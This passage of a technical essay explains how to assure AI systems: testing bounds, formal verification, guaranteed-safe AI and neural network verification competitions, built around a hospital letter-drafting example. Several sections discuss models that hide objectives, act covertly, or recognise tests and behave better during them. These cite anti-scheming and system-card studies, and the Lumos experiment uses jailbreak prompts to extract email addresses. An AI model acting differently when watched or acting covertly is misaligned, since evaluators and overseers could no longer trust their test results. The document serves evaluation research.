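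The argument holds fully only if the dishonest assistant conceals itself perfectly. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of failing to recognise each test, independently of the others, and reveals its dishonesty whenever it fails. Its chance of passing 50 tests is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so a clean record would be strong evidence of honesty. However, nobody knows what share of tests a real model would fail to recognise.

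Mechanistic evidence has the same problem. If a model represents its objective in a form that a probe cannot read, the probe gives the same result for both assistants. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that current interpretability is not sufficient for such claims, and that a probe may give a reproducible result without having found what matters for safety. They propose combining a probe, an intervention on the activations, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Agreement among the three would be more convincing than any one result.

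Their proposed trial of this method is narrower than their argument suggests. It covers only claims of the form "the model reliably does Φ in context C", where an assessor can judge whether the model did Φ in separate test cases. Their example is a model that refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons. Such claims concern bounded behaviour, so even a successful trial would not directly show that a model has no hidden objective.

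*The Open-Box Fallacy* starts from a regulator's decision about whether to permit a particular use. It argues that mechanistic knowledge is unnecessary where somebody can check the outputs independently, and insufficient where nobody monitors the system or can withdraw it. Even if researchers gave the hospital a complete and correct account of how the assistant chooses names, the hospital would still need to decide who looks for leaks after launch, how patients complain and who switches the assistant off.

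The paper sets six conditions for approval. The approval must cover a defined use, outsiders must be able to check the system, somebody must monitor it, a named party must be accountable, affected people must be able to contest its results, and there must be a procedure for withdrawing it. Each condition scores 1 or 0, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A hospital that meets every condition except monitoring therefore gets 0, although its average is 0.83. The assessment uses mechanistic evidence alongside behavioural tests, independent review, and the views of experts and affected people.

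The paper also warns that finding a problem inside a model does not mean anyone can correct it. It cites work by Basu and colleagues in a clinical setting that found a 53-point gap between how well hazards could be detected from the model's internal representations and how well the model's outputs dealt with them.

The two papers would probably agree that good behavioural evidence is enough for the hospital's leak rate. They also disagree less about hidden objectives than their titles suggest. *The Open-Box Fallacy* accepts that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that mechanistic evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the difference between claiming "this model has no hidden objective" and claiming "this hospital may use this model for letters".

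They still seem to differ on whether a regulator may permit a use when nobody can support the claim about objectives. The six conditions do not rule this out. Permitting the use is reasonable for hospital letters, because each leak affects few people and the hospital can withdraw the assistant after the first ones. It is a poor choice where the first failure could be catastrophic or the model can hide its failures from the monitor, and in those cases Seth and Sankarapu have the better argument. If mechanistic evidence also turns out to be unreliable, they want governments to require narrower claims, which is more honest than accepting weak evidence. They would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release with behavioural tests alone.

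### From outputs to harm

The hospital's claim is about drafts, whereas patients care about whether they are harmed. A stranger's name in a draft does no harm if the clinician deletes it, but if it stays in the letter it can do great harm, for example by telling a violent former husband which clinic a woman attends.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to make claims about such outcomes, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

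1. a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
2. a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
3. a verifier, which provides a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

They point out that without a world model, a verifier can only relate inputs to outputs. At the hospital, the world model would include what clinicians do with drafts and who opens the letters. Suppose it implies that at most 1 in 20 leaked identifiers gets past the clinician and reaches someone who could misuse it. With a leak rate below 1 in 100,000, harm would occur in fewer than 1 in 2 million letters. But clinicians may come to trust the assistant and stop reading its drafts carefully. The 1 in 20 figure would then be wrong, even though the assistant had not changed.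 Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example from traffic, where a self-driving car's safety record may stop being a good guide if people start driving more aggressively around it.

They suggest including uncertainty about the world model in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps justifies at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confidence that the safety property holds in the real world. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this is about 90 per cent.

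Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the guarantee. Ad hoc testing is at level 1 and a standard set of tests at level 2. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, meaning a limit that is mathematically guaranteed to hold but may be higher than the true probability. The hospital's 95 per cent confidence is weaker, because an unlucky sample can lead to a wrong approval. They want at least level 8 for strong guarantees, since tests assume that the test inputs resemble those in real use. Max Tegmark, a co-author, argues in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, as drugs are. However, clinical trials produce statistical estimates, so the drug precedent supports requiring something weaker than a proof.

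The most common criticism concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack a complete set of symbolic rules for deriving guarantees, and that nobody could collect accurate enough data about starting conditions. He mentions the Perseverance Mars lander, where the guarantee covered the onboard software but not the landing. He expects AI to help prove theorems, but considers modelling and specification harder.

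Nora Ammann, another co-author, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a world model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model can show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Her biological example is a check on whether a virus can infect people. The check would compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells to find any pair that could let the virus in, without simulating a whole body. It would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but a guarantee can tolerate errors in that direction.

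It is unclear whether anyone can carry out such a check. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds describes the biology that proposals of this kind require as wildly beyond the state of the art. Steve Omohundro, also a co-author, defends a much simpler arrangement in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and a "gatekeeper" would stop the synthesis machine from making anything else. This is far easier to verify, but only because verification no longer involves predicting harm. The board judges which sequences are safe, and the guarantee covers only whether the machine keeps to the list.

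Ammann concedes that the approach is not promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommends it for fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grid control. Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, replied that advocates talk about closed domains when defending the work's feasibility but about current or near-future AI when arguing for its importance. He called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several funded projects were under way.

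Monitoring a system during use is worthwhile even when its developers have a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can detect when they fail, such as when a gust lifts a drone faster than its designers allowed for. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, which goes too far. His point about closed domains is stronger, and Ammann largely concedes it.

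A gatekeeper could still help with part of the hospital's problem. Before a draft goes to the clinician, a simple program could check every word and number in it against a list of ordinary vocabulary and the names and numbers that belong in that patient's letter. Engineers could verify this program without knowing anything about the model. It would stop other patients' hospital numbers and most of their surnames. It would miss surnames that are also ordinary words, such as Baker, and identifying descriptions, such as the headteacher with the liver transplant.

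## Test the system and state how much the tests cover

Suppose the hospital's testers run its assistant on requests picked at random from the operating domain and find no draft containing another patient's identifier. Whether this supports the claim of fewer than 1 leak in 100,000 drafts depends first on how many drafts they checked.

### How many drafts the claim needs

Let p be the true leak rate. If the drafts are independent, the probability of n drafts without a leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so the testers look for the value of p at which its probability drops to 5 per cent:

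(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This value is the 95 per cent upper bound on the leak rate. After 100 drafts without a leak, it is 2.95 per cent. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The hospital therefore needs about 300,000 drafts without a leak, or nine months of its letters, to get the bound down to 1 in 100,000. At 99 per cent confidence it would need about 460,000.

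A test that allows no leaks often rejects good systems. An assistant that leaks once in 200,000 drafts is twice as good as the claim requires, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300,000 drafts without a leak. The hospital can improve these odds by checking more drafts and tolerating a few leaks:

| Leaks allowed | Drafts needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 200,000 |
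|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,051,000 | 57% |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 300,000 drafts, find one leak and then carry on to 474,000, they give the assistant a second chance to pass. An assistant with a leak rate of exactly one in 100,000 drafts would then pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

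### Why testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates

Aviation regulators want failure rates below one per billion hours. By the same formula, engineers would need to run a system for about 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without a failure to show that it meets this standard.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument well known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is over a million years when testing a single copy. With 10,000 copies running at once, it is still 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

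Engineers can find and repair faults until a statistical model predicts that the failure rate is low enough, but progress slows down because the most frequent faults show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a command and control system whose mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.7 while the total testing time rose by a factor of 12. It also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

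The other way is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in 10,000 hours, two of them will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But when Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are harder than others. A hospital that uses one language model to check another should expect correlated failures too, particularly if both models learned from similar text.

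Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which matters for language models. If a system receives few inputs in service and testers can run those inputs quickly, testing takes much less time. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their million years become 16 days. Testers can similarly run a language model on many requests in parallel, so testing 300,000 drafts is feasible. But someone still has to decide whether each draft contains a leak, and Butler and Finelli point out that judging outputs often takes longer than running the program. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and found that inexpensive simulation had moved the doubt from the number of tests to the test equipment and the oracle.

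They also objected to readers who had taken a fixed limit from their first paper, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Engineers still disagree about what the argument implies for certification. Some reject failure probabilities for software altogether, while others cite it to defend aviation's reliance on a disciplined process. Littlewood and Strigini reject that defence, because following good practice does not guarantee an extremely low failure rate and hardly anyone has collected data on how well the practices work. They seem to be right. If a risk analysis needs a failure rate of one in a billion hours, approving the software on other grounds leaves a gap in the analysis. They recommend designing the wider system so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable.

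### What earlier evidence can add

A clean record on its own is weak evidence about the distant future. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) assumed a form of complete ignorance beforehand and calculated that a system which has run for t hours without failure has a 50 per cent chance of running for another t hours without failure. An engineer can conclude after 1,000 failure-free hours that a system will probably last a million only if they already believed nearly as much before the test.

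For more modest claims, a justified prior belief can greatly reduce the testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only as much prior belief as the evidence supports, then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with that belief. The paper's example is the claim that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers did in 2013. The standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people needs 69 million, but one who is only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

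The hospital can do the same calculation. Suppose its engineers have verified the filter that checks every name and number in a draft against a list, and are therefore 90 per cent confident that the leak rate is at most 1 in a million. In the most pessimistic case that fits this belief, the rate is exactly 1 in a million with 90 per cent probability and 1 in 100,000 with 10 per cent. The odds in the assistant's favour start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, which is 95 per cent. Each clean draft multiplies them by about 1.000009, so the hospital needs

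n = ln(19/9) ÷ 0.000009 ≈ 83,000 drafts.

With only 10 per cent confidence at the start, the answer is about 571,000.

The 90 per cent therefore needs its own evidence. A track record provides only limited evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use puts the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). The method needs eight successes out of eight to reach 90 per cent, and the new project has to be similar to the old ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify conventionally, which is also the better option for the hospital.

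### Four assumptions behind the number

All these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble real ones, the tests are independent, the oracle is accurate and the system does not change.

Real requests are the easiest source of representative inputs. The bound applies to requests picked the way the testers picked them, and a determined attacker picks differently. If 1 phrasing in 1,000 makes a chatbot reveal something, a person who tries 1,000 phrasings has a 63 per cent chance of getting it at least once.

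Tests are not independent when they share a cause of failure. Suppose the 300,000 drafts concern only 3,000 patients, with 100 drafts each, and that leaks depend entirely on the patient's record, so that either all of a patient's drafts leak or none do. The hospital has then run only 3,000 independent tests, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when an assessor merely suspects that test results are correlated, a clean record can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. This is because a system whose failures come in clusters can produce a long clean run before it meets one, whereas scattered failures suggest that there are no clusters. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence should not run the tests, because even good results will eventually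 lower that confidence.

If the oracle misses 10 per cent of leaks, the bound after 300,000 clean drafts rises to 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 in 100,000. The claim then narrowly fails, and the hospital needs about 333,000 clean drafts. The testers can estimate the miss rate by planting leaks. If they plant 100 and the oracle finds 90, its true detection rate could be as low as 84 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so the hospital would need about 357,000 clean drafts. Since either estimate may now be wrong, the risk of a wrong approval could be as high as 10 per cent.

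This correction works only if the planted leaks resemble the real ones. If the oracle misses every misspelled surname, testing more drafts won't reveal how often the assistant leaks them. Errors in the answer key are also hard to notice. *The Checking Problem* describes a wrong answer in the key that passed every automatic check. Two models lost marks for being correct, and a third looked perfect because it gave the same wrong answer. The error was noticed only because the result was implausible.

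Testers should also record what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. It shows that counting failures without distinguishing these two kinds can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. The paper also notes that if a car brakes and nothing happens, nobody can see whether the braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The hospital has an easier task, as long as it saves the drafts before clinicians correct them.

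The last assumption is that the software doesn't change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests to use the same software version that the claim covers. Zhao and colleagues considered a car maker that updates its software after driving 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed.

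### Coverage of the domain, the requirements and the neurons

"The tests achieved 100 per cent coverage" means nothing until somebody says what they covered.

To measure coverage of the operating domain, the testers divide it into cells. They might distinguish 2 types of letter, 20 hospital departments, 3 lengths of patient record, and patients with and without a relative at the same address, which makes 240 cells. If 300,000 drafts were spread evenly, each cell would get 1,250, and finding no leaks in a cell would bound its leak rate at about 1 in 400. But real requests are not spread evenly, and a random sample of 300,000 would contain only about 30 letters about twins. If 1 in 100 of those letters leaks, as supposed earlier, there is a 74 per cent chance that these 30 show no leak. The testers can address this by testing extra letters about twins and reporting them separately, since adding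 them to the main sample would make it unrepresentative.

Coverage of requirements is the share of written requirements that at least one test addresses. The hospital's specification lists five identifiers and some exceptions, such as the mother's name in a newborn's letter, and a few dozen tests would cover all of it. These tests are worth writing because a random sample may not include a newborn's letter. But the measure doesn't account for requirements that nobody wrote down.

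Neuron coverage is meant to do for neural networks what structural coverage does for conventional code. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) introduced it as the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The paper's tool searched for inputs that both raised this share and made similar networks disagree, and it found thousands of errors in image classifiers and other networks.

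Later experiments cast doubt on whether coverage helped to find these errors. Li and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that the errors came from the search for inputs that fool a network. Dong and colleagues compared 100 networks to reach the conclusion in their title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea most directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added a term to existing attack methods to increase neuron coverage and examined the resulting tests. Tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, used less natural inputs and were biased towards certain outputs. These networks were small by current standards and mostly classified images, so the results may not carry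 over exactly to language models, but there is no good reason to expect better results there.

The analogy between neurons and program branches is weak. A branch either runs during a test or does not, and if no test runs it, its instructions are untested. A neuron computes something for every input, and whether it counts as active depends on a threshold the tester chose. An engineer can also trace an untested branch back to a requirement, but cannot do this for an inactive neuron.

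Programs and networks can both have faults that only certain combinations trigger, but combinations also matter more in a network because nearly every output depends on thousands of neurons at once. For example, suppose a network with two neurons adds their activations and fails if the sum exceeds 1.5. One test gives activations of 1 and 0, and another gives 0 and 1. Neuron coverage is then 100 per cent, but neither test triggers the failure that occurs when both activations are 1.

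A useful coverage statement for the hospital would report how many drafts were tested, how the testers picked the requests, how many drafts fell in each important cell (including the 30 about twins), which requirements had no test, and how many planted leaks the oracle found. Reporting neuron coverage as well would add no useful information.

### Statistical certification with Lumos

The hospital can sample from a stream of real requests. A developer who wants to test something rarer or more hostile has to construct the population of prompts and describe it precisely enough for others to check. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such descriptions. The paper uses "certification" to mean a statistical estimate with a stated confidence. Such an estimate is evidence for a formal decision to issue a certificate, but does not replace that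 decision.

A Lumos program describes the prompts as a graph. In one example, each node is a harmful question and lines connect questions with similar meanings. The program then

1. picks a first question at random, with weights that the programmer sets;
2. picks a second question from the neighbours of the first, and a third from the neighbours of the second, without repeats;
3. puts the three questions to the model as one conversation;
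4. passes the answers to a judge, which returns 1 if all three are safe and 0 otherwise;
5. repeats this n times from the same starting state and calculates an interval for the probability of a safe conversation.

To keep the runs independent, the judge and any other outside tools must not retain information from earlier runs or change between runs. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is the Clopper–Pearson interval. If the true rate were at the lower end, a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were at the upper end, a result at least as bad would be equally rare. If 12 of 200 answers are correct, the interval runs from 3 to 10 per cent.

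Chaudhary and colleagues obtained this interval for Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images, when they showed it simulated street scenes in heavy rain and asked whether a right turn was possible. In clear weather the interval was 78 to 88 per cent. The road was clear in every scene, so the right answer was always yes. A model that declines to turn because of poor visibility is wrong under this specification without being obviously dangerous, though Chaudhary and colleagues describe the drop as a critical safety risk. The braking results are more worrying. When asked in clear weather whether it had to stop, Llava, another such model, was correct only 19 to 30 per cent of the time, and in one scene it called the road clear when there was a barrier straight ahead.

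A second experiment tested whether two small language models would reveal email addresses from the Enron archive when random mixtures of jailbreak instructions came before the request. With one answer checked per prompt, both models appeared to protect the address 94 to 99 per cent of the time. A tool that computes guaranteed bounds over all the answers a model could give to a prompt put Qwen-3's protection rate between 52 and 76 per cent, so the model leaked the address with a probability of at least 24 per cent. The results differ because the first figure depends on the default settings for picking tokens, while the second counts every possible answer. A certifier needs the first figure if the certificate fixes those settings, and the second if users can change them.

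The method's main weakness is that somebody has to choose the graph and the weights. The interval is valid only for the population of prompts they define, and real attackers do not pick jailbreaks at random. The samples were also small, and even 200 answers without a failure would only put an upper bound of about 1.5 per cent on the failure rate. But a written program lets a critic see which prompts the developer left out and rerun the test with them included.

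### Models that recognise tests

Random sampling does not help if the model behaves differently because it is in a test. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and never leaks in those. Only the remaining n(1 − r) tests say anything about its normal behaviour, so the bound after a clean record becomes

3 ÷ (n(1 − r)).

For 300,000 drafts and r = 0.9, the bound is 1 in 10,000, ten times what the hospital claims. With r = 0.99, it is 1 in 1,000, and there is no bound if the model recognises every test. Increasing n helps only if the testers know r.

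Researchers can measure how well models distinguish tests from real use, but these measurements do not give r for a particular set of tests. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic reported that the model said it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of the conversations from an automated audit. It may have recognised tests more often than that, since a model can do so without mentioning it. When the researchers suppressed internal representations connected with awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour increased in some of the tests.

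In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of covert actions in their tests dropped from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, and their experiments showed that this awareness itself made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, and that this makes testing before release less reliable.

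The hospital can largely avoid the problem when measuring its leak rate. Before launch, it can send the assistant copies of real requests as they arrive and keep the drafts away from clinicians. These are the same inputs the assistant would receive in service, so nothing in them reveals a test. This does not work for situations too rare or too dangerous to wait for. To find out whether the assistant would conceal a fatal surgical error, the testers probably have to invent one, and an invented case may contain details that reveal it is a test.

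## Prove what can be proved about the network

No matter how many letters the hospital tests, an untested request may still cause a leak. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, so it does not depend on which inputs the testers picked or on whether the model detects a test. Current methods can prove useful properties of small and medium-sized networks. For language models they can prove much less, mainly limits on how often short answers to a single prompt break a rule.

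Researchers call this work neural network verification. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs, a verifier has to show that no input x in X produces an output f(x) in U.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which each lie between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The claim is that y never exceeds 1.5, so U contains every value above 1.5. X is a square with sides of length 1.

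The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates the range of each step in the network from the ranges of its inputs. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second's. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2, a range too wide to prove the claim. In fact, y could reach 2 only if x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ were both 1, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it treats the two terms as independent, even though they depend on the same inputs.

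Splitting the square into two cases solves the problem. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the same argument works with the inputs swapped. So y never exceeds 1, and the claim is true. Branch and bound generalizes this procedure. The verifier calculates a bound, and wherever the bound is too loose, it splits the problem and bounds each part separately.

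Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both terms gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1,

because the inputs cancel out. Verifiers that carry straight lines like this through the layers, instead of plain ranges, use linear bound propagation. The lines are still approximations. At z = 0 the line gives 0.5 while ReLU gives 0. As a result, this bound cannot prove that y is at most x₁ + x₂, although that is also true. When both inputs are 0, the bound still allows y to be 1. Splitting proves it easily, since x₁ − x₂ cannot exceed x₁ + x₂ when x₂ is not negative.

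A verifier is sound if it never declares a false claim proved. It is complete if, with enough time, it finds a proof or a counterexample for every claim. The inputs 1 and 0 give y = 1, so they are a counterexample to the claim that y never exceeds 0.9. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, since it sometimes returns "unknown". Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks, because fixing the sign of every ReLU's input makes the network linear, and the maximum of a linear function is easy to find.

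Complete verification can take a long time because a network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Verifiers avoid checking every combination separately because many neurons keep the same sign for every input in X and never need a split, and a good bound can settle a large group of combinations together.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to check ten properties of a set of experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons in six layers. The five inputs describe the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and four possible turns, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property is that a network must not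 advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Reluplex adapted the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, and split the problem into cases by a neuron's sign only when it had to. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In the 2026 competition, tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools settled all of them, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

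A quarter of the claims about these networks were therefore false. Each counterexample gives engineers a specific encounter to examine, which a high average accuracy would not. The 139 proofs cover only one piece of advice at a time, so they do not show that the aircraft will stay apart, which depends on how both of them fly.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition, VNN-COMP, is the best regular measure of the field. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Eleven teams took part in 2026, and the main track had 24 sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets a year earlier.

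The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The Greek letters refer to two sets of numbers that the tool adjusts to tighten its bounds. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU, and α is the slope that the tool chooses for each neuron. β is a weight that allows a bound to use the assumption behind a split, such as x₁ ≥ x₂. The tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of its results were:

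| Network | Parameters | Claim | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Suitable advice in a given range of encounters | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | Stable or plausible estimates when sensor readings change | 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Generator of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | The obstacle appears at about the requested distance | 17 minutes | 8 | 12 | 1 |
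| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels leave the label the same | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | Not stated | Small changes to the pixels leave the label the same | 6 minutes | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The 94 per cent covers problems that researchers proposed and participants voted to count, so it is not a success rate for neural networks in general. The proposers also filter the problems: the CIFAR-100 set leaves out images that an older, simpler method could already verify, while the set in the last row deliberately includes claims that α,β-CROWN had failed to resolve in 1,000 seconds.

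A network's size alone is also a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about it. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but only 18 claims concerned the largest, an image classifier, and some of those allowed only a single pixel to change. One benchmark tested vision transformers, which are closer to language models. Its proposers had to shrink them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the resulting models classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly.

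Most claims about image classifiers concern local robustness. For a particular photograph of a cat, the verifier proves that the label remains "cat" as long as no pixel changes by more than, say, 1/255 of its range. This rules out attacks within that limit, but the proof does not cover other photographs, even of the same cat from another angle. Thousands of these proofs would not show that the classifier recognises cats, so they cannot replace tests on representative data.

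Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, that labels 84 per cent of test images correctly. For 66 per cent of the images, a verifier could prove that the classifier still gives the right label after any change of up to 2/255. For the corresponding network with changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell to 57 per cent and the proofs covered only 35 per cent of images. Ordinary classifiers label well over 90 per cent of these images correctly. A certifier would therefore have to decide whether a proof of stability is worth many more mistakes on unaltered images.

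Verifiers also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 such answers, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one. A false counterexample is easy to expose by running the network on it. A false proof is more dangerous, and it is harder to notice because the organisers generally learn of it only if another tool finds a real counterexample. They now include some problems whose answers are known in advance and others with a deliberately hidden counterexample that standard searches are likely to miss.

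The tool in second place, Vibecheck, shows why this matters. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It settled 3,108 claims and is not on the list of tools that gave wrong answers. A certifier would still want more than a good competition record before relying on any verifier, whoever wrote it. In the long term, the organisers aim to require each tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check. The checker could be much simpler than the verifier, and engineers could then concentrate on getting the checker right.

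### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Many proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A network may perform millions of additions, and a different processor or software library may perform them in a different order.

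Suppose a verifier correctly proves that a network's output is at most 1.5 in real arithmetic, and that the output reaches exactly 1.5 for some input. The deployed network rounds its calculations, so it might return 1.5000001 for that input. Verifiers round their calculations too, so a verifier's bound may be slightly wrong even in real arithmetic. In 2021, Jia and Rinard exploited such errors to find inputs that violated robustness claims a verifier had supposedly proved.

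VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 because of this problem. In earlier years, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of breaking the property, so one tool could receive credit for proving a property and another for refuting it. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the allowed inputs, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of the software. If a tool reports an output above 1.5 but the organisers get 1.49995, the tool still receives its points because the difference is within 0.0001, but the result no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but doesn't show what would happen on other hardware.

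In practice, engineers can certify a network despite rounding errors by proving a stricter limit than the requirement. If the output must stay below 1.5, they can prove that it stays below 1.49 and show separately that rounding on the aircraft's computer adds less than 0.01. One competitor, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Developers also often store weights with fewer digits to save memory. This changes the function the network computes, so a proof about the original network does not cover the stored one.

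### Randomised smoothing

When a network is too large for a verifier, a developer can sometimes build a more stable classifier around it and certify that instead. In randomised smoothing, the new classifier adds random noise to an image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 how stable the result is. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the original network gives the winning label with probability at least p (more than one half), the label stays the same for every image within a distance of

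R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In the worst case, all the noisy copies with a different label lie in one direction, and R is how far the image must move in that direction before they make up half of the total.

Suppose a first batch of noisy copies suggests the label "runway", and the network then gives all 100 further copies that label. By the formula used for the hospital's drafts, the chance of another label is at most 2.95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. So p is at least 0.9705, Φ⁻¹(p) is at least about 1.89, and with σ = 0.5 the radius R is about 0.94. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, a change of this size could alter every value by about 4/255, or one value by nearly its whole range.

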